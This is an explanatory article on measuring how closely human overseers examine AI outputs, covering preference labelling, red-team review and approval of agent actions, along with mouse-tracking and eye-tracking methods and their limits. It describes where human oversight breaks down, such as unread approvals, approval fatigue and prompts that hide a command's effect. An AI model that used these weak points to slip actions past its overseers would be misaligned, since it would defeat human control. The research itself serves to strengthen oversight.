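# Measuring how closely human evaluators examine AI outputs

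## What scrutiny is, and why a verdict does not show it

In the oversight of AI systems, scrutiny is the work a person does on an output before judging it: reading it, understanding it, checking it against evidence or a standard, and taking the result into account in the verdict. An overseer is any person whose judgement of an AI output is used to correct or control the system. Companies that build and use AI rely on overseers at several points, and usually receive only a verdict, such as "response A is better", "the attack failed" or "the command may run". Giving a verdict takes one click, which looks the same whether the person studied the output for ten minutes or never read it.

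Scrutiny is narrower than oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks call for it, and assesses oversight's effectiveness by the harm it prevents. An overseer who scrutinises an output closely may still lack the authority to stop it, while one who approves a hundred outputs unread does no harm if they all happen to be fine.

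### Three jobs that end in a verdict

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Lambert (2025) describes the basic procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their answers, which are called preference labels. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. Some labelling interfaces offer five or eight grades, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but developers have often reduced these to a binary choice before training.

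The method relies on labellers to read both responses and choose between them for decent reasons, because the reward model learns from whatever drove their choice. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that labels can pass on to models, along with prefix bias, in which the opening of a response has an outsized effect on the preference. Labellers who stop reading early would be likely to show prefix bias, but a strong first paragraph can also sway people who read to the end, so the bias alone does not prove that labellers stopped early. AI models now supply part of the feedback, and the leading laboratories do not publish how much, but according to Lambert these laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

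Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and red-team review means judging from the records of those attempts whether the model misbehaved and how badly. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as successful. Evaluation was mostly automated, with classifiers used in 39 papers and language models acting as judges in 35, while 13 used human annotation (many papers combined methods). Human reviewers matter more than these counts suggest, because Wan and colleagues recommend checking automated evaluators against a small human-labelled sample. The reviewer has to read the response, apply a definition of harm and, under some definitions, judge whether the output could do damage in practice.

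The third job comes with AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. Someone may have to approve those actions first, which means working out what each action would do and refusing it if the effect is dangerous or unwanted. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. People stopped paying close attention to what they approved, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes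 changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### The chain from display to verdict

All of these jobs require the same sequence. The interface displays the output and the facts needed to judge it. The overseer looks at the output, understands it, checks it against evidence or a standard, and gives the result weight in the verdict. Security research has long used similar sequences. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) divides a user's response to a security warning into noticing it, paying attention long enough to take it in, understanding it, and knowing how to apply it. Protection can fail at each step. Gaube and colleagues give similar preconditions for monitoring an AI system. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly.

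The chain can break before the overseer does anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working on people's files, and 31 of them involved approval prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and the overseer cannot learn what that code does from the prompt, however closely they read it. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) with a conventional prompt, 39 of 120 (32.5%) with a chronological log, and 29 of 120 (24.2%) with a different presentation of the same facts, though the estimate for that last step was compatible with no effect. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt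 to 85.8% with the final presentation. Someone who saw only the verdicts could have blamed the unsafe approvals on careless people, although much of the difference came from what the screen showed.

Later steps fail for other reasons. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most visitors to encrypted websites did not look for the lock icon, and other work in which most users did not understand the browser's security symbols. Checking also depends on knowledge as well as effort. Wan and colleagues noticed during their own labelling that an annotator who programs can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. An overseer may also have a doubt and not express it in the verdict. Repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software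 practitioners make permission decisions.

No measure covers the whole chain. Each observes one link and leaves the rest to inference.

| Link | What has to happen | What a researcher can record | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed | The interface shows the output and the facts needed to judge it | Screen contents | Whether anyone looked |
| Looked at | The overseer's eyes rest on the parts that matter | Eye position, text revealed by the mouse, time | Whether the words made sense |
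| Understood | The overseer grasps what the output claims or would do | Spoken thoughts, answers to questions | Whether the overseer tested the claim |
| Checked | The overseer compares it with evidence or a standard | Sources opened, searches made | Whether the comparison was sound |
| Weighed | The result affects the verdict | Verdicts on known faults | Which earlier link failed, if the verdict is wrong |

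An overseer who never scrolled to the paragraph containing the error almost certainly did not check it, unless they already knew what it said. Scrolling to it is much weaker evidence that they checked it, since people can open all the relevant material and still miss the fault. Cranor also warns against treating the sequence as strictly linear, because people skip steps and repeat them. An experienced engineer may recognise a destructive command at a glance and reach a sound verdict while leaving a very short record.

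### Why accuracy is not enough

Counting how often the overseer is right is a poor way to measure scrutiny when faults are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. An overseer who approves everything unread is right about the 980 good outputs, for an accuracy of 98.0%. A careful reviewer who catches 70% of the faults and wrongly rejects 2% of the good outputs is right, on average, about 14 faulty outputs and 960.4 good ones, for an accuracy of 97.4%. The overseer who reads nothing therefore scores 0.6 points higher while letting through all 20 faults instead of 6.

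More generally, let *p* be the share of outputs with faults, *h* the share of faults that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The reviewer's accuracy is *ph* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), while approving everything has an accuracy of 1 − *p*. The reviewer is more accurate only if *ph* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which for the reviewer above means faults in more than about 2.8% of outputs. Below that rate, a manager who ranks reviewers by accuracy will reward one who approves everything without reading it. Reporting *h* and *f* separately, as signal detection theory does, avoids this problem but requires knowing which outputs were faulty.

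Real red-team data can resemble the invented case. Wan and colleagues labelled 1,040 responses to one kind of attack and counted 48 successes, so a reviewer who marked every response as a failed attack would have agreed with 95.4% of their labels. OpenAI's Moderation classifier, one of the automated evaluators they compared, matched 92.3% of the labels but missed 35 of the 48 successes.

Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve reflexively, noting that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This is plausible, but the rate doesn't establish it, because most commands are safe and should be approved, and a plan gives people more to disagree with. A test with a known correct answer provided firmer evidence. During a coding study, a research vendor replaced one permission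 prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it.

Preference labelling often has no known answer to test against. Lambert stresses that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be correct or both wrong. His example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this difficulty. In the model, a careful labeller picks the first response with probability *p*, roughly the share of the population that would prefer it, and a careless one flips a coin. If *p* is 0.6, careful labellers pick the first response 60% of the time and careless ones 50%, so seeing that choice multiplies the odds that the labeller was careful by only 1.2. If opinion splits evenly, the label gives no information about whether the labeller was careful.

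Treating a labeller who doesn't read the responses as a coin flip probably underestimates how often they agree with others. Where people tend to favour length, a labeller who always picks the longer response will agree with others more often than chance.

### Process tracing

Decision researchers had the same problem when studying how people choose between gambles. For centuries they inferred reasoning from choices, which was enough for theories meant only to predict choices. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data in the development and testing*, call these as-if models and contrast them with process models, which also describe the mental steps behind a choice. A single choice can fit expected utility theory, prospect theory and several rules of thumb at once, though these describe different thinking.

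One of those rules, the priority heuristic, specifies steps that imply people should look at a gamble's worst outcome more often and for longer than at its best. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen tested this in 2008 with records of what people inspected before choosing, and the records were largely inconsistent with the heuristic. The 2011 article also considers a case in which a person's choices fit a theory but their spoken thoughts do not. Its authors suspect that most researchers would discard the thoughts, which they accept for an as-if model but not for a process model. To say that an overseer scrutinized an output is to make a claim about process, so by the same reasoning a record of how they worked can be evidence against that claim even when every verdict looks right.

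Process tracing means recording what a person does over time before a decision, in order to infer how they made it. *Process-tracing methods in decision making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) defines the resulting data as "time-dependent, predecisional observations". These may include mouse positions, clicks, spoken thoughts or fixations (short periods in which the eye rests on one spot). Read strictly, the definition excludes an explanation that a labeller writes after choosing, although the paper's list of methods includes thoughts that people report in retrospect.

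They sort the methods into four groups:

- Subject reports collect what people say about their thinking.
- Movement-based measures follow the eyes, the mouse, or the items that a person opens on an information board.
- Peripheral psychophysiology infers arousal and effort from signals such as pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance.
- Neural techniques, such as functional MRI, record activity in the brain.

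Subject reports and movement-based measures bear most directly on scrutiny because they can identify a particular passage. For example, eye fixations show where in the text a person was looking, which a raised heart rate does not.

The 2017 article also places the methods on two axes. Time resolution is how finely a method can follow events. An eye tracker can take several hundred readings a second, while functional MRI often needs one to three seconds per reading. Distortion risk is how far a method intrudes on the process it records. People may behave differently in front of a camera or microphone, the way a method presents information may change their strategy, and a setting such as an MRI scanner may be too artificial to resemble ordinary work. The authors placed the methods on this second axis mostly by judgement, and they acknowledge that, with some exceptions, nobody has investigated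 distortion systematically.

### Construct validity and reactivity

A trace is still a proxy, because nobody can observe understanding directly. This makes scrutiny what psychologists call a construct, and any measure of it needs to be justified. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. The idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), and AI researchers have recently used it to ask whether benchmarks of "reasoning" measure reasoning.

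Two tests central to the original idea of construct validity, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to benchmarks, also suit measures of scrutiny. Convergent validity requires that different measures of one construct agree. Discriminant validity requires that a measure track its construct more closely than it tracks other things. If time on an item measures scrutiny, then labellers who take longer should also open more evidence and catch more known faults, and their time should not merely reflect the length of the text or a phone call during the task. Agreement can mislead when two measures share a flaw. For example, reading time and time with a text box open both rise if the labeller walks away from the desk. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds content validity, which requires that a test represent all the important aspects of the phenomenon.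 A measure of a single link cannot meet that requirement because it leaves out the other links.

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by measuring it. A labeller who knows that a camera is tracking their eyes may read every line, while one who has to open each piece of text with the mouse may skip some to save effort. Reactivity is distinct from construct validity, because a measure can accurately capture how closely a person reads under observation and still be a poor guide to how closely they normally read. Anthropic's test dealt with part of the problem by not telling the testers which behaviour mattered, though they knew they were being evaluated. If that knowledge made them more careful than usual, developers at work catch less than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers were also working in an artificial environment with no project of their own at risk, which could have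 made them less careful than developers at work.

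## Hiding the text until the reader points at it

Researchers can learn which parts of an output someone looked at by hiding all of it and making them uncover it piece by piece. This needs no camera, because the computer only has to store what it revealed and when. The main weakness is that every look takes some effort, which can change how people read.

### From covered cells to blurred pages

Decision researchers have used information boards since the 1970s. A board is a grid of options and their attributes, such as the prices and sizes of four phones, and every cell stays covered until the participant opens it. In Mouselab, the computerised version, participants open a cell by clicking on it or moving the pointer over it. The program logs which cells they open, in what order and for how long.

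Small design choices determine what such a log can contain. In *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008) ran two experiments in which students chose among four phones. In the first, a cell stayed open once a student had clicked on it, so the log could not show a second look. In the second, the cell closed when the pointer left, and a student who wanted to see a price again had to reopen it.

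The logs also need to be compared with a baseline of random clicking. A common summary is the Payne index, which counts the steps between cells that stay within one option, subtracts the steps that stay within one attribute, and divides by the sum of the two. A score of 1 means the person examined one option at a time, and −1 means they compared the options attribute by attribute. Someone opening cells at random would score zero on average only if the grid had as many attributes as options. When Reisen and colleagues simulated random searches of their participants' grids, the average scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.62, so an analyst who compared real scores with zero could have mistaken random clicking for a strategy.

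Model outputs rarely come in separate cells. For continuous material, researchers blur the whole display and let the participant clear a small patch of it. In *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017), each click reveals a small circle of an image at full resolution. In ten experiments with online crowd workers, covering charts, websites, graphic designs and photographs, clicks approximated eye fixations reasonably well. Clicks also gave cleaner data than continuous mouse movements. But because each click is deliberate, the tool records what people "consciously choose to examine" and misses quick, unplanned glances.

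Other tools attach the clear patch to the cursor. In *MouseView.js*, Anwyl-Irvine, Armstrong and Dalmaijer (2021) tested one whose patch is 5% of the screen's width by default. Fifty people used both the tool and an eye tracker, and the two measures of how long they spent on one picture rather than another were highly correlated. The test only had to distinguish two large pictures side by side, whereas working out which word a person is reading requires much finer resolution.

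### How cursor positions become reading times

Mouse Tracking for Reading applies the same idea to text. The participant sees a blurred passage with a small clear region around the cursor, and moves the mouse along the lines to read. The software converts the cursor's time-stamped coordinates into reading times for each word.

The analysis first assigns each cursor position to a word and merges consecutive positions on the same word into a single visit, the equivalent of a fixation in eye tracking. It then discards visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the cursor was probably just passing over the word, and visits longer than 4,000 milliseconds, when the reader may have been distracted. The remaining visits add up to the word's total reading time. Researchers can also count only the time from the first pass through the text, which *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language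 Processing* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) calls first-pass reveal time.

Researchers can adjust both default limits. The DiLi Lab, which distributes a lightweight version of the software, advises them to check the sampling rate before choosing the limits. The lab's own experiments used 40 samples a second, so the 160-millisecond limit spans six or seven samples. Popescu and Nisioi (2025) recorded 20 a second in *Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data*, so the same limit spans about three.

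The evidence that these times reflect reading comes mainly from Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*. Participants sometimes rested the cursor on individual words and sometimes swept it along the line, slowing down where the text got difficult. The resulting word times correlated well with eye-tracking data for the same English passages, and more strongly than self-paced reading times did. Self-paced reading is an older method in which readers press a key to bring up each word.

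This validates the method for what psycholinguists usually want to know, which is which words take readers longer on average. Auditors of oversight would want to know whether a particular labeller read a particular response, and individual reading times depend on much besides care. Popescu and Nisioi's five readers averaged between 436 and 604 milliseconds per word, so the slowest took 39% longer than the fastest, although all five answered at least 81% of the comprehension questions correctly. *Blind Mice* (Carlin-Coleman, 2025) found that trackpad users had longer reading times than mouse users but otherwise read in much the same way. Ding and colleagues masked the top or bottom half of every word and found that small losses of visual information could slow readers disproportionately. Differences in hardware would therefore affect any ranking of labellers by raw reading time.

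### What labellers read before choosing

De Langis, Walker and colleagues used this method in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) to build PreferRead, a dataset of preference labels, each with a reading record. They drew 1,000 pairs of responses at random from the "helpful" part of an existing preference dataset, leaving out the longest tenth. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words in total. Three people labelled each pair, and the 300 crowd workers each earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. The researchers asked them to read as normally as possible, read both responses carefully and reread whatever they liked.

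The interface logged when the cursor entered and left each character, and the researchers combined these events into visits to words, using the same limits of 160 and 4,000 milliseconds. They also divided each item into the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. They counted a section as read only if the cursor spent at least a second in it, because people often moved the cursor across a response to reach something else.

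| Measure | Definition | Pairs of labellers who agreed | Pairs who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of words on which the cursor rested for at least 160 ms | 0.58 | 0.57 (no significant difference) |
| Re-reading | Returning to a section after moving to another | More common | Less common |
| Path length | Number of moves between sections before the choice | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Loop | Going back and forth between the two responses | Less common | More common |
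| Reading time | Milliseconds per word over both responses | 315 | 338 |

A labeller who reads the prompt, then one response, then the other, and chooses has a path length of 2. The average was 2.47, so most people did little more than one pass. They re-read at least one section in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the rejected response in 25.4%, and to the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74.0% went back to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting, but people who had already decided and were looking for confirmation would do the same.

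Mean coverage was 0.55 for the responses and 0.59 for the prompt. Labellers did not necessarily ignore the remaining text, since readers spend very little time on words like "a" and "the", and a short word can be legible while the cursor rests on its neighbour. Labellers rarely skipped words near the start of a response but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones. These counts are far lower than a coverage of 0.55 would imply for responses of 130 to 140 words, so "skipped" must mean something stricter than falling short of 160 milliseconds, perhaps that the cursor never touched the word.

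De Langis and colleagues removed trials with coverage below 10%, which were 1.9% of the total, or about 57 of 3,000. They suggest that some workers had clicked ahead by accident and could not go back. Excluding these trials is reasonable in research on how people read, but it would be a mistake in a study of scrutiny, because they are the first place to look for labellers who don't read.

The upper time limit has a similar problem. Suppose a labeller stops on a suspicious figure for five seconds to work out whether it can be right. The software discards the visit as distraction, and the figure counts as unread if the labeller never returns to it.

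De Langis and colleagues also mapped which words got the most attention. They scored each word's total time from 0 to 5, relative to the labeller's other times, and averaged the scores across labellers to estimate each word's importance. Because the scores are relative, they can't show whether someone rushed through the whole item. It is also unclear whether longer looks mean greater importance. In Reisen and colleagues' second experiment, students more often opened the attributes they considered important, but did not spend longer on each piece of information about them. Even the link between importance and how often students opened an attribute is uncertain, because the grid listed the most important attributes at the top, where people may look more anyway.

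### Agreement between labellers is a poor test

De Langis and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so they tested their measures against agreement between labellers. Re-reading was associated with agreement, which they take as a sign that deliberate review produces better labels. Loops and slow reading were associated with disagreement, which they take as a sign of indecision. Loops are a form of re-reading, so the results are consistent only if going back once or twice means something different from going back repeatedly. The study's definition of a loop requires going back and forth at least once, but its discussion of agreement refers to labellers who did so at least twice.

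A bigger problem is that these comparisons mix differences between people with differences between items. When three people choose between two responses, they either all agree, giving three agreeing pairs of labellers, or split two to one, giving one agreeing pair and two disagreeing pairs. Every disagreeing pair therefore comes from an item that divided the labellers.

Overall agreement in PreferRead was 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If labellers picked each option about equally often, roughly 62.5% of pairs agreed, compared with 50% expected by chance. About 44% of items would then have been unanimous, supplying about 70% of the agreeing pairs. Comparing agreeing with disagreeing pairs therefore largely means comparing items that produced a consensus with items that didn't, and the second group probably contains more hard choices. Careful people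 slow down and go back and forth on hard choices. This alone could explain the difference of 23 milliseconds per word between agreeing and disagreeing pairs, even if all labellers were equally diligent.

This matters for de Langis and colleagues' proposal to flag labellers who re-read repeatedly as potentially low in confidence and those who read abnormally fast as potentially low in quality. The first flag fits poorly with their finding that re-reading was associated with agreement. Even if it applied only to loops, it would flag many people who examined a close pair carefully and found it close. Low confidence may be a good reason to give a label less weight in training, but not to suspect the labeller of carelessness.

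Coverage was almost the same whether or not labellers agreed, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of labels. This follows only if agreement measures quality. A response might have an excellent opening but an invented source in its last paragraph. Two labellers who stop halfway would agree in choosing it, while a third who reads to the end would choose the other response and be recorded as disagreeing. This could happen in practice, since labellers in PreferRead did tend to skip the ends of responses. Measuring how often it happens would require items with a known fault in a known place.

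Low coverage of a single item is also ambiguous. The labeller may have been careless, or the first sentence of one response may have revealed a misreading of the question that made the rest irrelevant. Comparing labellers on the same item helps a little. If two labellers covered 60% of both responses and a third covered 15%, it is less likely that the choice was easy, though the third may have spotted a decisive flaw sooner.

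High coverage does not prove that an evaluator paid attention to the text. A cursor moving along the lines at five words a second spends about 200 milliseconds on each word, which is long enough for most words to count as covered even if the evaluator is thinking about something else.

### How effort changes what people look at

All the data in PreferRead come from people who had to point at hidden text to read it. Decision researchers have long disputed whether having to uncover information changes behaviour enough to matter, and specifically whether Mouselab gives the same results as eye tracking with an uncovered grid.

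Lohse and Johnson (1996) compared eye tracking with hiding information until people pointed at it, using choices between apartments and between gambles. They found significant differences on ten measures, including what people chose. With eye tracking, people were faster and returned to information more often, but they examined a smaller share of it and searched less systematically. They were also more accurate on the gambles, particularly when the task was demanding. If the same holds for text, hiding a response could make labeling less accurate as well as slower.

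Reisen and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the differences between Mouselab and eye tracking were minor. Each of their 27 students made 12 choices with each method. The students saw a similar share of the grid's cells, 59% with Mouselab and 63% with eye tracking, and mostly compared the phones attribute by attribute in both. Afterwards they described their strategies in enough detail for the researchers to apply them mechanically. The described strategies predicted 69% of the Mouselab choices and 63% of the eye-tracking choices, a difference that was not significant.

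But the same experiment found large differences in how long people looked and how often they went back. A choice took 36.7 seconds with Mouselab and 20.4 with eye tracking. Students looked at cells 22 times per choice with Mouselab and 42 times with eye tracking. Almost all of that gap came from return looks at cells they had already seen, about 7 per choice with Mouselab and 25 with eye tracking. These differences matter little for identifying a decision strategy, which was the study's purpose, but they do matter for measuring scrutiny. Reisen and colleagues suspect that many of the return looks served to check a tentative choice, and such checking largely disappeared when each look required moving the hand. Some of the extra looks were probably the eyes wandering while the student thought, so the loss of checking is likely smaller than the raw counts suggest.

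The set-up may explain part of the remaining disagreement. The grid contained only attributes the students had chosen in advance, so they had less reason to ignore parts of it under either method. The study was also small, with usable eye-tracking data from only 20 people because of calibration problems with the other seven.

The study also does not settle whether Mouselab changes choices. Students saw some sets of phones twice, once with each method, and made the same decision in 73% of cases. The changed decisions in the other 27% could reflect the method, ordinary inconsistency or both.

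In an earlier comparison by van Raaij in 1977, twenty shoppers saw more than half of the available information when an eye tracker followed them looking at real coffee packages, and about a third when they used an information board four months later. The comparison is weak because only the first session used real packages and the sessions were months apart. Across the three studies, covering information raised the share that people examined in one, lowered it in another and barely changed it in the third, but it reduced return looks in all three.

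For preference labelling, this suggests that PreferRead's figure of 54% understates how often labellers go back when they can see the whole text. Labellers comparing two long responses normally glance between them, for instance to check whether both give the same date. If they have to steer the cursor back to the right line each time, they have more reason to rely on memory or a general impression. The blur also stops people from scanning a page for a number or a name, but it doesn't hide how long a response is, so a labeller who prefers longer answers can still choose by length.

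The interface may also partly explain the skipped endings. Workers received a fixed payment for ten pairs, so slower reading lowered their hourly earnings and gave them an incentive to stop once they had a favourite. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the interface is less natural than ordinary reading, but they had no comparison group that read the same pairs in plain text. PreferRead's labels matched the original dataset's 59% of the time. That dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement with their own annotators, so there is no sign that label quality collapsed. But different people made the two comparisons, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the blur.

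Participants were divided about the mouse tracking. Of 68 people who answered a survey after a pilot study, 20 mentioned it. Seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down, and de Langis and colleagues recommend adjusting pay when using the method. Eight were positive, and some of them felt that seeing only a small window of text helped them concentrate. If they were right, the blur made at least some labellers read more closely than they would have at work.

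## Eye tracking of people reading model outputs

An eye tracker records where people look while the whole text stays visible, so they can glance back with almost no effort. But the tracker's error in locating their gaze may be wider than a word, and researchers still have to infer what the reader was doing with the words.

### From eye positions to reading measures

Most eye trackers film the eye. To calibrate the tracker, the person first looks at a few known points on the screen. The software can then convert the pupil's position in the camera image into a position on the screen. Several studies of AI outputs used trackers that take 60 readings a second.

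The eyes move in quick jumps called saccades and take in detail during the fixations between them. Software separates the two using rules, such as counting a movement as a saccade if it is faster than 30 degrees of visual angle per second and exceeds set limits for acceleration and distance. On a screen 60 centimetres away, one degree is about a centimetre. Researchers then mark regions of interest, such as words, paragraphs or whole responses, and assign each fixation to a region.

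*The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual measures for single words differ in which fixations they include. First fixation duration covers only the first fixation on a word. Gaze duration adds any further fixations before the eyes leave the word, and total fixation time also adds later visits. Researchers usually take longer times to mean that a word needed more processing. In an experiment by Rayner and Duffy, people looked longer at a rarer word, such as "steward", than at a more common word of the same length, such as "student", in otherwise identical sentences.

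For larger regions, the usual measure is dwell time, the total time a person spends looking at the region. Definitions vary, and one standard for research on drivers also counts the saccade that brings the eyes into the region. Researchers have interpreted long dwell times as signs of interest, liking or difficulty. A regression is an eye movement back to earlier text, not counting the sweep from the end of one line to the start of the next. It may mean the reader is confused or is checking one statement against another.

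Researchers use pupil size to estimate workload because pupils widen with mental effort. But pupils also widen with arousal and narrow in bright light, so they may be wider for an output with a dark code block than for an all-white one, even if both take the same effort to read. Many trackers estimate pupil size by counting dark pixels in the camera image, and the count falls when the eye turns away from the camera, even if the pupil stays the same size. With two responses side by side, the one further from the camera's line of sight could therefore seem to take less effort. At best, pupil size shows that someone was working hard, possibly just to follow a badly written paragraph.

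### The eye-mind assumption

Inferring thought from gaze depends on an assumption that the psychologists Just and Carpenter set out in 1980. As Hooge and colleagues summarise it, where people look indicates what they are processing, and how long they look indicates how long the processing takes.

The assumption has good support in ordinary reading. The effect of rare words would be hard to explain if eye movements were unrelated to understanding. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), a survey of datasets, still describes a tight connection between the two. Rayner, a leading researcher on reading, argued that attention is usually either where the eyes are or already moving to where they will go next.

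Critics object that people can attend to something without looking straight at it. Readers often skip short words and can still understand the sentence. The eyes also sometimes land on a different word from the intended one, and during mind wandering their movement along the lines can depend little on the words. The most serious objection for measuring scrutiny is that long looks have several possible causes. Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, reviewed 23 studies with 778 participants that compared AI-generated material with human or other non-AI material. They found no gaze pattern that held across text, images and video. When a study had other evidence of why people looked longer, that evidence more often pointed to difficulty, uncertainty or checking than to preference.

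Even if eye movements perfectly revealed what a labeller had taken in, they would not show whether the labeller had checked it. Hooge and colleagues recommend recording task performance along with gaze, because otherwise researchers cannot tell which strategy the eye movements served. In one experiment they discuss, people choose between two food products. Some may choose the bigger one and others the one without fat, and no choice counts as an error. Preference labelling has the same weakness whenever neither response is known to be better. Eye movements are easier to interpret when people search for a target, because they either find it or do not.

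### Design faults that can produce false findings

*Threats to the validity of eye-movement research in psychology* (Orquin and Holmqvist, 2018) lists several faults in the design and analysis of eye-tracking studies. An audit of overseers could easily repeat some of them.

Comparing gaze times across different texts can mislead, because people look longer at longer or rarer words whether or not they are examining them more critically. A fair comparison would show different readers nearly identical outputs, for example with one fact changed.

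An eye tracker yields dozens of metrics, and testing many of them raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers test ten independent metrics at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Eye-movement metrics are usually correlated, so the true risk is somewhat lower, but researchers still need to correct for the number of tests or choose their metric in advance.

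Software defaults can also change the results without anyone noticing. Hooge and colleagues say that reasonable limits for detecting fixations are a minimum duration above 60 milliseconds and a minimum saccade above one degree. The second limit could merge fixations on neighbouring short words, which may be less than a degree apart. The software would then report fewer, longer fixations and more skipped words.

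*Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)* (Dunn, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) offers a standard for what studies should disclose. It is separate from a paper on the empirical foundations for such a guideline, which its authors retracted because it relied on two references they should not have used (Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*).

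Orquin and Holmqvist also warn about total dwell time, which is roughly the number of fixations multiplied by their average length. Two overseers can each spend six seconds on a paragraph but examine it differently. One might make 24 fixations of a quarter of a second while reading it through, and the other 12 fixations of half a second on a single confusing clause. Reporting the number, length and location of fixations separately would distinguish them.

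The last important fault is using too few trials. Reading times vary widely between responses, so a handful of responses gives a poor estimate of a person's reading habits.

### How precisely a tracker can place a look

Orquin and Holmqvist give a formula for how often a tracker assigns a look to the correct region. Suppose that the region is a circle of radius *r* and that the tracker displaces every fixation by a distance *d*, both in degrees. The share of fixations it still records inside the region, called the capture rate, is:

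[2*r*² arccos(*d*/2*r*) − ½*d*√(4*r*² − *d*²)] / (π*r*²)

If the true fixations fill the circle evenly, the recorded ones fill a second circle of the same size with its centre *d* away. The formula divides the area where the two circles overlap by the area of one circle. The arccosine is in radians, and the formula applies when *d* is at most 2*r*. With a larger error, the circles do not overlap and the tracker captures none of the fixations.

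For *r* = 0.5° and *d* = 0.5°, the overlap is about 0.307 square degrees and the circle's area is 0.785, so the capture rate is 39%. The table gives the same calculation for larger regions and for an error of 4°, which is plausible for a webcam. The examples assume a screen 60 centimetres away.

| Region | Radius | Captured with an error of 0.5° | Captured with an error of 4° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short word, 1 cm across | 0.5° | 39% | 0% |
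| A short paragraph, 8 cm across | 4° | 92% | 39% |
| One of two responses side by side, 25 cm across | 12° | 97% | 79% |

The share of fixations that a tracker records inside a target depends only on the ratio of its error to the target's radius, so a webcam matches fixations to paragraphs about as poorly as a good laboratory tracker matches them to words. Capturing 90% of fixations requires a radius about 6.4 times the error, which is 3.2° for the laboratory tracker and more than 25° for the webcam. The webcam's circle would be nearly as wide as a 27-inch monitor.

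Real text departs from the assumptions because words and paragraphs are not round, fixations may cluster near the middle of a region, and the error usually varies across the screen. Clustering near the middle would raise the capture rate, as would a generous margin around the region. But in dense text the margin contains other words, so more fixations on those words would be counted toward the region.

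A good laboratory tracker can therefore support the claim that a particular labeller looked at a particular paragraph. Claims about single words need large type and wide line spacing, and preferably many readers. A webcam can usually show which of two large responses someone was looking at, but not which sentence. More data won't fix this if the error is always in the same direction.

The tracker records the missing looks on neighbouring text, so a sentence that the labeller skipped may appear to have been read, while the one they studied appears to have been skipped. This weakens what should be a tracker's most useful evidence, that an overseer never looked at the passage containing the fault.

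### What gaze shows about preferences

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they judged pairs of responses from OpenAssistant, an existing collection of human-labelled conversations. All participants had at least a master's degree. Each judged responses to 30 prompts from a set of 45 and could skip up to 15 prompts that they felt unqualified to assess. They read and rated one response, then the other, and then chose between them. Because the responses appeared one after the other, the recordings cannot show people looking back and forth to compare them.

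Responses averaged 58 words, and readers did not fixate on about half of the words. They made 0.78 fixations per word, and their first fixations averaged 0.34 seconds. If the other fixations were about as long, they read at roughly 0.27 seconds per word, or about 225 words a minute. That is an ordinary reading speed, so the lack of fixations on half the words does not mean that readers ignored half the text.

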